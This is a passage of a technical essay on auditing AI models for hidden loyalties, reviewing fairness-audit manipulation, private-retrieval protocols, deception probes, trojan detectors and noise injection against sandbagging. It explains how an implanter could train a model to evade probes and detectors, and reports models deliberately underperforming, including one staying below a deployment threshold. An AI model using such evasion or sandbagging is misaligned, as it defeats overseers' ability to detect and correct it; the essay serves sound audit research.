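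Public policy questions are rarely as clear-cut as whether somebody is smiling. Two honest advisers may disagree about whether a minister should close a hospital, and a threshold loose enough to accept both answers would also accept quite slanted ones. Private reference answers should therefore work better for facts and calculations than for advice.

### How few answers need changing

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) counts the answers that a developer must falsify to pass an audit. Suppose that an audit has 200 questions about each of two groups, and that the gap between the groups' approval rates exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. Changing one answer moves one group's approval rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so the developer can pass by changing two answers.

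In general, the developer must change at least (|*d*| − *ε*) × *n*ₘᵢₙ answers, rounded up, where *n*ₘᵢₙ is the number of questions about the smaller group. An unbalanced audit is even easier to cheat. If only 40 of the 400 questions concern the minority, changing one answer moves that group's approval rate by 0.025.

The auditor can respond by planting check questions, whose genuine answers the auditor already has. People may have labelled them for the auditor, or the auditor may have put them to the developer's public service beforehand. Let *n* be the number of questions, *m* the number of falsified answers and *k* the number of check questions, and let *q* be the probability that a check question looks like any other to the developer. Each one exposes the manipulation with probability *qm*/*n*, so, as with random prompts, the chance that at least one does is

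1 − (1 − *qm*/*n*)ᵏ.

Suppose 20 of the 400 questions are check questions and the developer cannot recognise any of them, so *q* is 1. If the developer falsifies two answers, the auditor has about a 10 per cent chance of noticing. If it falsifies 40, which would hide an excess gap of 0.2, the chance is about 88 per cent. That chance drops to 64 per cent if the developer recognises half of the check questions.

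Check questions are therefore good at catching large manipulations but poor at catching small ones. A 95 per cent chance of catching two falsified answers requires 598 check questions under the formula, more than the whole audit contains.

### A secret sample from a shared list

Godinot and colleagues propose R²esPIR, a protocol that makes the developer answer before it knows which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and the developer first agree on a large list of candidate questions that represents the model's real work. The developer answers them all, stores the answers in a table and sends the auditor a commitment, a short value that prevents the developer from altering the table later. The auditor then picks a random sample of the questions, fetches only those answers and calculates the gap.

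The auditor fetches the reference answers without revealing the sample by using private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading an entry in someone else's database without the owner learning which one. The auditor writes a list of zeros with a single 1 marking the table column that holds the wanted answer, then encrypts the list. The developer multiplies its table by the encrypted list, which it can't decrypt. The zeros cancel every other column, so the result is an encrypted copy of the wanted column, which only the auditor can read. The developer does the same calculation over the whole table whichever answer the auditor wants, so it learns nothing about the choice.

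Fetching an answer is fast enough to be practical. In their tests, it took about one millisecond from a table of 128 kibibytes, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers at one bit each, and 3.6 seconds from a table of 8 gibibytes.

The auditor could avoid all this by demanding the whole table, but the developer may regard its model's answers as a trade secret. Under R²esPIR the auditor learns no more than in an ordinary audit of the same size. Once the developer has committed to the table, the auditor could ask for the sampled answers openly, but fetching them secretly also keeps the check questions hidden from the developer, so the auditor can reuse them.

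A stronger alternative would be to run the model itself on encrypted questions, so the developer would never see a list of candidates. For a neural network, this requires encrypted calculations at every layer, and Godinot and colleagues consider it too restrictive in practice.

### What the secrecy gains

A developer that does not know the sample has to make the whole list look fair, with something to spare in case the sample comes out worse than the list. Let *d* now be the gap on the whole list and *N*ₘᵢₙ the number of candidates about the smaller group. Godinot and colleagues prove that the developer will pass with probability at least 1 − *α* if it changes

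(|*d*| − *ε* + √(2 ln(4/*α*) / *n*ₘᵢₙ)) × *N*ₘᵢₙ

answers, rounded up. The square root is the safety margin. With 2,000 candidates and 400 sampled questions, both evenly balanced, and an excess gap of 0.01, a developer that wants a 95 per cent chance of passing can be sure of it by changing 220 answers.

The theorem gives a sufficient number but does not show that the developer needs that many. A normal approximation to the sampling error suggests that 84 would be enough. The table below uses this approximation to compare the developer's options. It assumes 20 unrecognisable check questions, approval rates near one half, and a tolerance above 0.21, which the theorem's safety margin requires.

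| Answers the developer falsifies | Share of all answers | Passes the fairness test | Escapes the check questions | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 400, knowing the questions | 0.5% | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| None of 2,000 | 0% | 41% | 100% | 41% |
| 10 of 2,000 | 0.5% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 40 of 2,000 | 2% | 75% | 67% | 50% |
| 84 of 2,000 | 4.2% | 95% | 42% | 40% |
| 220 of 2,000 | 11% | nearly 100% | 10% | 10% |

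A developer that knows the questions gets away with cheating nine times in ten. If the sample is secret, its best option succeeds about half the time, which is little better than the 41 per cent chance it would have by answering honestly. (That chance is so high because 400 questions are too few to measure an excess of 0.01 reliably.)

The developer can no longer falsify just enough answers to meet the tolerance. It has to falsify extra answers, which makes detection more likely, or accept a real risk of failing. This effect shrinks as the sample grows, because the outcome becomes more predictable. A longer candidate list does not by itself make detection more likely. The chance of detection by check questions depends on the share of answers that the developer falsifies, and 10 in 2,000 is the same share as 2 in 400.

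For the same reason, the published experiments probably overstate the improvement in detection. In one, a model predicts whether American defendants will reoffend, and the developer tries to hide half of a racial gap of 0.164. The number of falsified answers rises from 39 among 1,389 to 156 among 2,778. With 20 check questions, the chance of detection rises from 37 to 60 per cent. But 156 changes would remove the entire gap. Godinot and colleagues use that figure because the theorem's margin is larger than the tolerance, so the developer cannot reach the target that would guarantee success. By the normal approximation, a developer that accepted an 80 per cent chance of passing would need at most about 94 changes, and its risk of detection would be 42 per cent.

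Small gaps are still hard to detect. In an experiment on hate speech, the gap was 0.008 and the smaller group made up 8 per cent of the list. The chance of detection was below 3 per cent, even with 50 check questions and a secret sample.

### Hiding among ordinary users

Auditors can also try to hide that they are auditing by sending private questions through the same channels as everyone else. Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, assume that a platform cannot tell such questions from normal traffic. Realistic questions are often sensitive, and hospitals, employers and campaigning organisations may each hold only a few. In the paper's scheme, each organisation keeps its questions private and shares only how many it asked about each group and how many favourable answers it received.

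The danger then is that an auditor works for the developer. In a simulation, 20 honest auditors tested how a language model classified comments about Christians and Muslims as toxic. The true gap between the two groups of comments was −0.23. Even when the developer saw none of the honest auditors' questions, two colluding auditors who reported invented numbers were enough to bring the estimated gap within the tolerance, and a third made it positive.

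Biswas and colleagues limit the damage by having every auditor ask a fixed number of questions in each round. Each honest auditor then gives less weight to auditors whose latest figures do not fit their earlier ones. With this defence, no moderately or very unfair model passed, even when 49 per cent of the auditors were dishonest, although nearly fair models remained the hardest to judge. The dishonest auditors in these tests worked separately, but a developer with several allies would presumably coordinate them.

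### From fairness to hidden loyalties

An insider who controls the servers could use the same trick to protect a secret loyalty. In the minister's case, the technical lead could send every question from the auditor's account to a clean copy of the model. The auditor would then never test the model that advises civil servants.

Private reference answers would not reveal the switch. They work in a fairness audit because a developer that fakes equal approval rates has to depart from the answers the auditor expects. Here, the clean copy gives exactly the even-handed advice the auditor hopes to see, so it would not depart from the reference answers. In the fairness audit, the detection rate is likewise zero when the reference answers are already fair.

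A check question for this purpose needs an answer that a real user received. The auditor could send a request to the public service from an ordinary account, repeat it in the audit and compare the replies. Because a language model rarely words its advice the same way twice, the auditor would have to compare many replies to see whether one set was more slanted. The request would also have to meet the loyalty's activation condition, or both sets would be equally fair.

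Access to the model's internal computations may help more. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to recognise when a developer had reported a model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. Across 1,500 small classifiers, access to the internals was decisive, and the early layers helped most. For estimating a fairness gap, extra questions and computing power helped auditors more than access to the internals did. If the developer will hand over the weights, the auditor can run the model on separate hardware, where the developer cannot change the answers.

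Even so, a model's genuine answers can be misleading about how it behaves on other questions. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study a developer that must answer truthfully but may later switch to any model that gives the same answers to the audited questions. If the developer's type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers, no way of choosing the questions is better than random sampling, because one answer gives no information about the others. If the auditor has asked a tenth of all possible questions about each group, two models that agree on all of those answers can still differ by 1.8 in their demographic parity gap, out of a possible 2.

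In experiments on three datasets, with models ranging from simple linear ones to large collections of decision trees, the more flexible models were harder to audit. Choosing the most evasive version usually reduced accuracy by less than 1 per cent. On the two larger datasets, the versions that performed best were easy to audit, so an honest developer would be unlikely to produce an evasive one by accident. Language models are far more flexible than these. A developer with such a model does not have to lie, as Godinot and colleagues point out, because it can train the model to give the expected answers on the audit set and to serve another aim everywhere else.

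R²esPIR does not prevent this. Suppose all 2,000 candidates were questions from anonymous members of the public, which the minister's model answers honestly. The technical lead could then commit to the model's genuine answers and let the auditor fetch any 400 in secret. Because the protocol shows the developer every candidate, adding requests from civil servants would help only if the weights were already final when the auditor and the developer agreed on the list.

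## Training detectors on data the implanter has not seen

An auditor who has the final weights can examine the model's internal computations as well as what it writes. As the model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations, which may differ between fair and slanted advice even when the two read alike. The auditor can train a probe, a small classifier, to detect such a difference. If the auditor keeps the training data private, the technical lead who built the minister's model cannot rehearse this part of the audit exactly. But the lead can train a similar probe and adjust the model until that probe finds nothing. How much the private data protects the audit then depends on how much the auditor's probe differs from the lead's.

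### How an auditor trains a probe

The auditor starts with labelled examples, say 500 conversations with slanted advice and 500 with fair advice. They run the model on each one and record the activations at one layer, either at the last token of the reply or averaged over all its tokens. Each conversation becomes a vector *h* with several thousand entries. The auditor then fits a direction *w* and a constant *b* so that the score *w*·*h* + *b* is high for slanted advice and low for fair advice.

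The usual method is logistic regression, which Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, write as follows. With *N* examples and a label *y* of +1 or −1 for each, choose *w* and *b* to minimise

(1/*N*) Σ log(1 + e^(−*y*(*w*·*h* + *b*))) + (*λ*/2)‖*w*‖².

The sum grows when an example scores on the wrong side of zero. The last term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit chance patterns in the data.

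Finally, the auditor sets a threshold, for example the score that only 1 per cent of fair conversations exceed. This choice can greatly affect how many deceptive cases the probe catches. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in AI agents, describes a probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979 (0.5 is chance). It caught 56.8 per cent of deceptive cases at a false-alarm rate of 2 per cent, but only 18.9 per cent at 1 per cent. Even at 1 per cent, an auditor who runs 2,000 conversations should expect about 20 false alarms, so someone still has to read the conversations that the probe flags.

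The auditor may need only a few examples of bad behaviour, so a private dataset can be easy to replace, as a secret key should be. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained honesty probes on one to ten dishonest replies. Using 340 honest replies, instead of matching the number of dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of the best probes by 0.055 on average. In a spam-detection task, they also had a language model write extra positive examples. Doubling the number of positive examples this way helped about as much as doubling it with real ones, but increasing it ten or twenty times made the probes worse.

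Finding examples of the right kind is harder. The auditor has no conversations in which this model is known to serve the minister, and would not need a probe if it did. It has to train the probe on related behavior, such as lies that a model told on instruction, and hope that the probe also responds to the loyalty.

### From ordinary lies to hidden goals

There is now good evidence that a probe can carry over in this way. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts, half of which end in a statement that the earlier conversation shows to be false. In a typical transcript, an assistant answers a question and then says, truthfully or not, that the answer was accurate. They trained probes on this dataset and tested them on two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. Only one of them was lying. They removed the models' written reasoning,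 so the transcripts did not show which one. One of their probes separated the two models with an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94 per cent of the lies at a false-alarm rate of 3 per cent. Earlier work in 2026 had found probes ineffective in this setting.

This approach could spare an auditor some of the search for the condition that triggers the hidden behavior, because the auditor can ask about hidden goals in any conversation. It works only if the model's activations encode that its denial is false. They may not if the model has only learned a habit of slanting advice to civil servants.

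Hollinsworth and colleagues have released their training data, so an implanter can train the same probe. Their result on hidden goals does not show how the probe would perform against a model adjusted to pass it. An auditor who wants a probe that the implanter does not have must change something about this one.

### Which parts are worth hiding

The auditor could hide the random seed, the type of probe, the layer, the labels or the examples themselves.

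The seed offers almost no protection for a simple probe. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights has a single best direction, so two runs on the same data find the same one. *Probing the Probes* (2025) discusses an exception. If a direction separates the examples perfectly and nothing limits the weights, there is no finite best solution, and the result depends on the optimisation method. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest margin between the two groups, while Adam gives a significantly different one, but an implanter can easily try both methods.

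Changing the type of probe may barely change the direction it finds, or may make it less accurate. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (2026) compared three types on a vision model that recognises individual animals. Logistic regression and a support vector machine, another standard linear classifier, found almost the same direction in the later layers. Subtracting one group's average activations from the other's gave a different direction but a much weaker probe, with an AUROC for an animal's sex that never exceeded 0.77.

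The choice of layer adds few possibilities. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, has 62 layers, and an implanter can train a probe on every one. Some layers are also poor choices. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple factual statements were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated versions of the same statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 systematically labeled true statements false and false ones true. Probes from the middle layers worked on both versions.

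Keeping labels secret may matter less than expected. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, instructed Gemma 3 models to answer factual questions falsely and labelled all the replies deceptive. The models answered correctly anyway in 29 to 41 per cent of the replies. The probes detected these replies about as well as the real lies, so they were probably responding to the instruction to deceive. An implanter who used similar instructions could expect to get a similar probe without seeing the auditor's labels.

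The training data is the part of a linear probe most worth keeping secret, if any part is. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compared eight earlier linear probes and found that they differed most in the composition of their training data, which affects what a probe picks up besides lying.

### How close a stand-in has to be

Suppose the auditor's probe and the implanter's stand-in for it are unit vectors *A* and *B*, with an angle *φ* between them. Suppose also that activations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and that slanted advice shifts them by 3 along *A*. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the auditor's probe catches 75 per cent of slanted replies. The implanter then trains the model so that slanted and fair advice score the same on *B*. This removes the part of the shift that lies along *B*, leaving a shift of 3(1 − cos²*φ*) along *A*.

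| Angle between the probes | Cosine | Remaining shift along *A* | Slanted replies the auditor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.0 | 0 | 1% |
| 26° | 0.9 | 0.57 | 4% |
| 46° | 0.7 | 1.53 | 21% |
| 60° | 0.5 | 2.25 | 47% |
| 90° | 0 | 3 | 75% |

A stand-in probe 26 degrees from the real one is therefore almost as useful to the implanter as the real probe. If the stand-in is 60 degrees off, the auditor still catches nearly half of the slanted replies.

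Accurate probes also tend to resemble one another. If the auditor's probe and the stand-in each point within 26 degrees of the direction in which the loyalty shifts the activations, they are at most 52 degrees apart. The auditor's probe can differ more from the stand-in if the loyalty leaves a strong trace, because a probe can then be well off the true direction and still work. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues found five mutually perpendicular directions in one model that all separated true from false statements well across many subjects (*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, 2026). An auditor could pick one of them at random, but an implanter who knows the procedure can find all five.

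Real activations do not vary equally in all directions, and this makes the ordinary angle misleading. Ying and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 dimensions but vary mainly along fewer than 100. Two probes can differ greatly in the thousands of quiet dimensions and still give nearly the same scores. To allow for this, they weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much the activations vary in each direction:

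*A*ᵀΣ*B* / √(*A*ᵀΣ*A* × *B*ᵀΣ*B*).

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose activations have three independent dimensions, with a variance of 100 in the first and 0.01 in each of the others. Let *A* be (1, 3, 0) and *B* be (1, 0, 3), since their length does not affect the result. The weighted cosine is 0.999, so *A* and *B* are practically the same probe on ordinary text, even though their ordinary cosine is 0.1, an angle of 84 degrees.

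In the real model, too, a probe trained on statements that are true by definition, such as "a triangle has three sides", had an ordinary cosine near zero with one trained on facts about the world. Yet it sorted those facts into true and false with an AUROC of 0.99. Across all pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, while the ordinary cosine explained 56 per cent. An auditor who checks only the ordinary cosine could badly overestimate how secret a probe is.

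A model trained to pass one probe may still fail another, even if the two probes agree on ordinary text. In the three-dimensional example, training could lower the score on *B* by moving activations along the third dimension, which *A* ignores, so the auditor's probe would still work. But a model can also learn to evade probes that the implanter did not train it against. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) trained five models to evade one type of probe. Another type, left out of that training, also failed to flag any of the five, although it worked again on a different set of test prompts.

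### How similar independent probes are

Probes trained on separate samples from the same pool of data give very similar results. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) split a parts-of-speech dataset into two halves of about 88,000 words with no sentences in common, and trained separate probes on each half at all 24 layers of a small model. A measure based on each probe tracked how the model learned parts of speech during training, and the median correlation between the measures from the two halves was 0.93. Parts of speech are much simpler than loyalty, but the result suggests that drawing a fresh sample hides little from an implanter who knows the source.

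Writing new examples from the same template may not help either. *Rift* (2026) used honest answers and lies about 12 facts in each of three subjects: geography, science and history. A probe trained on any one subject had a perfect AUROC of 1.0 on the other two. *Rift* warns that the lies all followed the same template, so the probe may have learned the template rather than deception. If so, the probe would be a poor lie detector, and an implanter could take advantage of this by copying the template and writing about different facts.

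Training on a different kind of data can produce a very different probe. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on seven sets of questions to predict whether a model had answered correctly. The ordinary cosine between probes was mostly below 0.5, and above 0.7 only for two sets of general-knowledge questions. The low cosines alone could be the illusion just described, but most of the probes also performed substantially worse on other sets.

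The differences were larger in Kumar's tests on deception. One dataset contained lies told on instruction, another deceptive role-play, and a third answers that contradicted what the model appeared to believe. In the largest Gemma 3 model, each probe had a perfect AUROC on its own kind of deception. The role-play probe reached 0.774 on instructed lies, while the probe for contradicted beliefs scored 0.502 on role-play, which is no better than guessing. The probe for instructed lies scored only 0.147 on contradicted beliefs, so far below 0.5 that it usually ranked the deceptive answer as the more honest one. These last two probes are therefore inversely related, and an implanter could learn something about one from the other.

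Secret examples protect best when the implanter cannot guess what kind of deception they show, but given these results, a probe trained on one unusual kind is likely to miss others, possibly including the loyalty. Ying and colleagues found that probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were nearly useless when a model changed its answer to agree with the user, with an AUROC of about 0.55. This gap is worrying if the loyal model shades its advice to please somebody.

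Broader data makes probes more reliable. Ying and colleagues trained a single probe on all their datasets, and it worked well on every one. Kumar found that changes of style, such as having the model talk like a pirate, could make a probe on the largest model no better than guessing. After training on four styles, the probe reached an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others. But an implanter can also collect broad data, and two probes that respond to deception in general will probably be more alike than two that each respond to one narrow kind, so the auditor may have to give up some secrecy to get a probe that works.

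### A detector with random parameters

The random seed can be more useful in a detector more complicated than a linear probe. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, built an early example that looks for backdoors, also called trojans, in small classifiers. Their detector sends the suspect model ten queries and passes the answers, rather than activations, to a small neural network that scores how likely the model is to contain a backdoor. To train the detector, they made 2,048 clean models and 2,048 with randomly chosen backdoors, then adjusted the queries and the scoring network together until it could distinguish the two groups.

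An attacker who had a copy of this detector could always defeat it. The attacker added the detector's score to the training loss, so the model learned its ordinary task, the backdoor and how to pass the detector at the same time. The model's accuracy barely fell.

Xu and colleagues responded by drawing the scoring network's weights at random, keeping them fixed, and adjusting only the queries to suit that network. The attacker knew the whole procedure except the random numbers and the resulting queries. Carlini and colleagues consider this kind of secret legitimate, and it can be replaced quickly. Making the 4,096 training models took about 14 hours for one of the tasks, but the auditor can reuse them. Training the original scoring network and its queries took only 125 seconds, which gives a rough idea of how long a new draw would take.

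In a test of whether secrecy helps, the attacker drew a different random network, adjusted queries for it, and trained a backdoored model to pass the resulting detector. The defender then ran its own detector on that model. The table gives the AUROC as a percentage for triggers that replaced part of the input and triggers that blended into the whole of it.

| Task | Trigger | Attacker does not prepare | Attacker prepares against another draw |
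|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Inserted | 99.4 | 88.5 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Blended | 99.5 | 81.9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Inserted | 97.0 | 94.8 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | Blended | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| Spoken commands | Inserted | 96.6 | 88.9 |
| Spoken commands | Blended | 91.9 | 90.5 |
| Electricity use | Inserted | 99.9 | 97.3 |
| Electricity use | Blended | 100.0 | 88.8 |
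| Film reviews | Inserted | 96.8 | 94.8 |

Detection got worse in all nine tasks, although the paper's text says it sometimes improved. That claim may come from comparing these figures with the original detector's results on unprepared models. That detector scored 92.0 on photographs with an inserted trigger and 89.2 on film reviews, both below the randomised version's 94.8 under attack.

The fresh draw clearly helped the auditor. The average AUROC under attack was still 89 per cent, whereas the fixed detector failed every time. But preparing against a single wrong draw also helped the attacker considerably, raising the average chance of ranking a clean model as more suspicious than a backdoored one from 3.8 to 11 per cent. The effect is larger at a strict threshold. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, a fall in AUROC from 96.2 to 89 per cent would cut the share of backdoored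 models caught at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate from about 57 to 28 per cent. An attacker with a bigger budget could also prepare against many draws.

### Testing detectors on models their builders have not seen

An auditor who keeps a detector secret still needs to know whether it works. The largest test of this kind was TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, announced in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 trained models, about half of them with backdoors. Research teams received some of these models to build their detectors. The organisers kept the rest for testing, partly because researchers might have worked out which ones had backdoors by inspecting them by hand. They ran the teams' software on these models on machines without a network connection.

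Testing on the hidden models revealed weaknesses that testing on the public ones had missed. In one round on image classifiers, a team's early detectors did very well on the public training models but poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did worse on the public models but better on the hidden ones, so it had probably stopped memorising details of the training set.

Many detectors were also too specialised. One team's entries for the third round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the second and fourth rounds, although all three rounds involved image classification. Another team's detectors worked on a wider range of models as the programme went on. Keeping the training models secret would not fix this weakness, because an implanter may produce a model the detector cannot handle without knowing the detector's limits.

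Repeated submissions could have leaked information about the hidden models. To check, the organisers also ran detectors on models held in reserve. In the cases they examined, detectors did not do significantly better on the main test set than on the reserve. An auditor could use the same check to see whether a private test collection is still a fair test.

TrojAI also shows how a probe can succeed for the wrong reason. The evaluators trained linear probes on 40 language models with backdoors to recognise when a trigger phrase had set off the hidden behaviour. At the best layer for each backdoor, the median AUROC was 0.993 and the mean was 0.935. Some probes did well even on the model's input, before any layer had processed it, which suggested they were detecting only the trigger phrase. The evaluators therefore added the last word of the phrase to the clean examples. Probes on the input then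 did no better than guessing. Performance still rose over the first few layers and levelled off after about the fourth, so probes on later layers were detecting more than that word.

These probes needed examples containing the real trigger, which an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty does not have. A realistic test would use models with known loyalties that the probe's builder had never seen. In the minister's case, a colleague of the auditor could train several models to favour other politicians, and the auditor could check whether the private probe flags them. Such collections are expensive for large models. TrojAI produced thousands of small classifiers, but one of its rounds on language models had 12 models for training and 12 for testing. With 12 test models, half of them clean, a detector that made no mistakes on them could still have a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent or 30 per cent.

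## Random changes to the model's weights, activations and inputs

Besides using fresh prompts and private probes, which leave the model unchanged, an auditor with access to the weights can add random numbers to the model's weights or activations. The technical lead who built the minister's model may expect this but cannot know which numbers the auditor will draw.

A model that hides something has to keep up the concealment while doing its ordinary work. The idea depends on the concealment being the more fragile of the two. If it is, some level of noise will break it and leave most of the model's competence intact. The model might then admit a secret loyalty or stop pretending to be bad at something.

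Random noise easily meets four of the five requirements for a key. It may not meet the fifth, which is that a different draw should change whether the hidden behaviour shows.

### Noise in the weights

Most of the evidence concerns sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test, for example to hide a dangerous skill. Sandbagging is convenient to study because researchers can measure it with a test score. Random damage should lower an honest model's score, so a higher score is suspicious.

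Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, turned this into a test. They added an independent random number to each weight, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*. They raised *σ* from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001 and ran a benchmark at every step. Beyond 0.01 the models became incoherent. If *b* is the score without noise and *m* the best score at any noise level, the improvement ratio is

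*φ* = *m*/*b*.

Each test repeated the sweep five times with new noise and kept the highest ratio, which took about 500 runs of the benchmark. The ratio cannot fall below 1 because the sweep includes zero noise, and a slightly lucky score in one of those runs is enough to raise an honest model's ratio above 1.

In the simplest experiments, models instructed to answer wrongly had higher ratios than honest models for every combination of model and benchmark. The gap was largest for Phi-3 Medium on school science questions (10.3 against 1.03) and among the smallest for Llama 3 8B on questions about hazardous knowledge (1.18 against 1.07). A high ratio on multiple-choice questions can be misleading, because a model that deliberately picks wrong answers scores worse than a guesser, so noise that merely made it guess would raise its score. Guessing helps little on open-ended maths problems, and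 there the ratio for two instructed models was still about 1.8, against 1.0 and 1.14 for the honest versions.

Tice and colleagues also tested password-locked models, which are trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. One such model reached a ratio of 5.0 on maths problems without the password, but noise never improved its score when the password was present.

Their most realistic case involved Mistral Large, which was told to do its best. While looking for the test files, it found a developer's note saying the company would not deploy a model that did too well at arithmetic. It then solved 66.6 per cent of 30 maths problems, and its reasoning for some wrong answers mentioned staying below the threshold. Two noisy versions each solved all 30 and never mentioned the note. This is unlikely to be luck, since a model with a two-thirds chance on each problem would solve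 all 30 about once in 190,000 attempts.

The particular draw mattered in these experiments. Depending on the model, 61 to 100 per cent of single sweeps gave a sandbagging model a higher ratio than any sweep gave the honest version. At 61 per cent, five independent sweeps would all fail less than 1 per cent of the time. Scores kept rising as Tice and colleagues tried more draws, up to 100.

### Models trained to underperform

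Noise has been much less useful against models trained to deceive an auditor. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on purpose: Cedar on many tasks, and Oak only on a hacking test. A blue team that did not know which models were which classified one of the five correctly. When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly.

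After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried weight noise on Cedar and Oak. They had first confirmed that their version of the method worked on models instructed to underperform, where it typically doubled the score. On the trained models, the average ratio of the score with noise to the score without it was 1.094 when the model was underperforming on a task and 1.038 when it was not. The standard deviations were 0.116 and 0.076, so the two groups overlap heavily. If both are normally distributed, an auditor who accepts a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would catch about 15 per cent of the sandbagging.

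The small difference that remained was not evidence of intent either. Noise helped most on the tasks where a model had fallen furthest below the original Llama model the red team had made it from (correlation 0.74). The pattern was the same after the password had unlocked the model, when it was no longer hiding anything. Noise can therefore show that a model is performing below its ability, but that can result from clumsy training as easily as from deceit.

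A change aimed at the suspected skill worked far better than a random one. Taylor and colleagues trained each model on a single correct solution to a task, which brought out the full ability of both sandbaggers. Cedar's score on the hacking test rose from 31 to 59 per cent. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so it is more useful for removing sandbagging than for proving it.

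Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared targeted and random changes to attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another. They recorded the activity of the heads in four models under instructions to answer honestly and under instructions to fail, and found the heads whose links to related heads weakened most under instructions to fail. Switching off a small share of these heads recovered more of the hidden ability than switching off the same number at random, in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of grouping the heads. Accuracy under instructions to answer honestly fell by at most 1.25 percentage points.

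The comparison slightly understates how well random selection can do, because it uses the average of 20 random selections and an auditor could keep the best one. A larger problem is that the targeted method needs a condition in which the model is known to be honest, and an auditor looking for an unknown loyalty has none. The method also has no secret key, so an implanter who follows the published procedure will find the same heads. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) similarly acknowledges that its account of how sandbagging works, which helps auditors design changes that reveal a hidden ability, could also help a bad actor train sandbagging that resists those changes.

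### Noise in the activations

Instead of changing the weights, an auditor can add noise to the activations while the model is running, a technique often called fuzzing. If *h* is the vector of activations at some layer, the auditor replaces it with

*h*′ = *h* + *ε*, with *ε* drawn from *N*(0, *σ*²*I*),

which means that every entry of *h* receives its own random number with standard deviation *σ*.

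In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tried fuzzing on models that keep secrets, which are closer to hidden loyalties than test scores are. They trained three kinds of model. The first gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. The second follows an encoded instruction in the prompt but will not explain it. The third assumes that the user is a woman, or in another version a man, and denies knowing the user's gender. A smaller language model then asked about the secret directly and had to guess it with the help of one technique at a time.

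The table shows the percentage of correct guesses for the word and the user's gender (random guessing would score 50 on gender). For the hidden instruction, it shows how similar the best of five guesses was to the real instruction, from 0 to 100.

| Technique | Secret word | Hidden instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Fuzzing | 1.4 | 16.8 | 57.1 |
| More random choice of words | 1.6 | 23.0 | 59.8 |
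| Descriptions of active internal features | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Supplying the first words of the reply | 4.3 | 95.9 | 95.5 |
| Having the model write the user's message | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

Fuzzing did slightly worse on all three secrets than making the model choose its words more randomly, and far worse on two of them than supplying the start of a reply. This was despite the fact that Cywiński and colleagues, unlike a real auditor, knew the secrets, so they could try many layers and noise levels on separate questions and keep the best. The little that fuzzing revealed came mostly from incoherence. For example, a noisy model might use an emoji associated with one gender, or ignore the question and give a hint.

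Incoherence also makes a noisy model's behavior hard to interpret. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) added fresh noise at every layer and found that it weakened models' refusals of harmful instructions. A model with no secret loyalty may therefore do things under noise that it would otherwise refuse, so an auditor who sees a noisy model flatter the minister has to check whether it also flatters other politicians.

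Noise might even make the minister's model look better in the audit. The model slants its advice only after recognising a civil servant with a real decision to make, and noise may disrupt this recognition more easily than it disrupts ordinary even-handedness. If so, noise would disable the loyalty before it disrupted the concealment, and the auditor would see fair advice.

### The seed and the kind of noise

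A random seed is the number that starts a random number generator and so determines all the noise in one draw. The implanter cannot predict the seed, but the distribution of the noise, its usual strength and the places where auditors add it are public. The implanter can therefore prepare for this kind of noise without knowing the seed.

Let *θ* be the model's weights and *L*(*θ*) a training loss that is low when the model works well, serves the principal under the activation condition and gives nothing away otherwise. To prepare for weight noise, the implanter minimises the average loss over all possible draws,

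E[*L*(*θ* + *ε*)], with *ε* drawn from *N*(0, *σ*²*I*),

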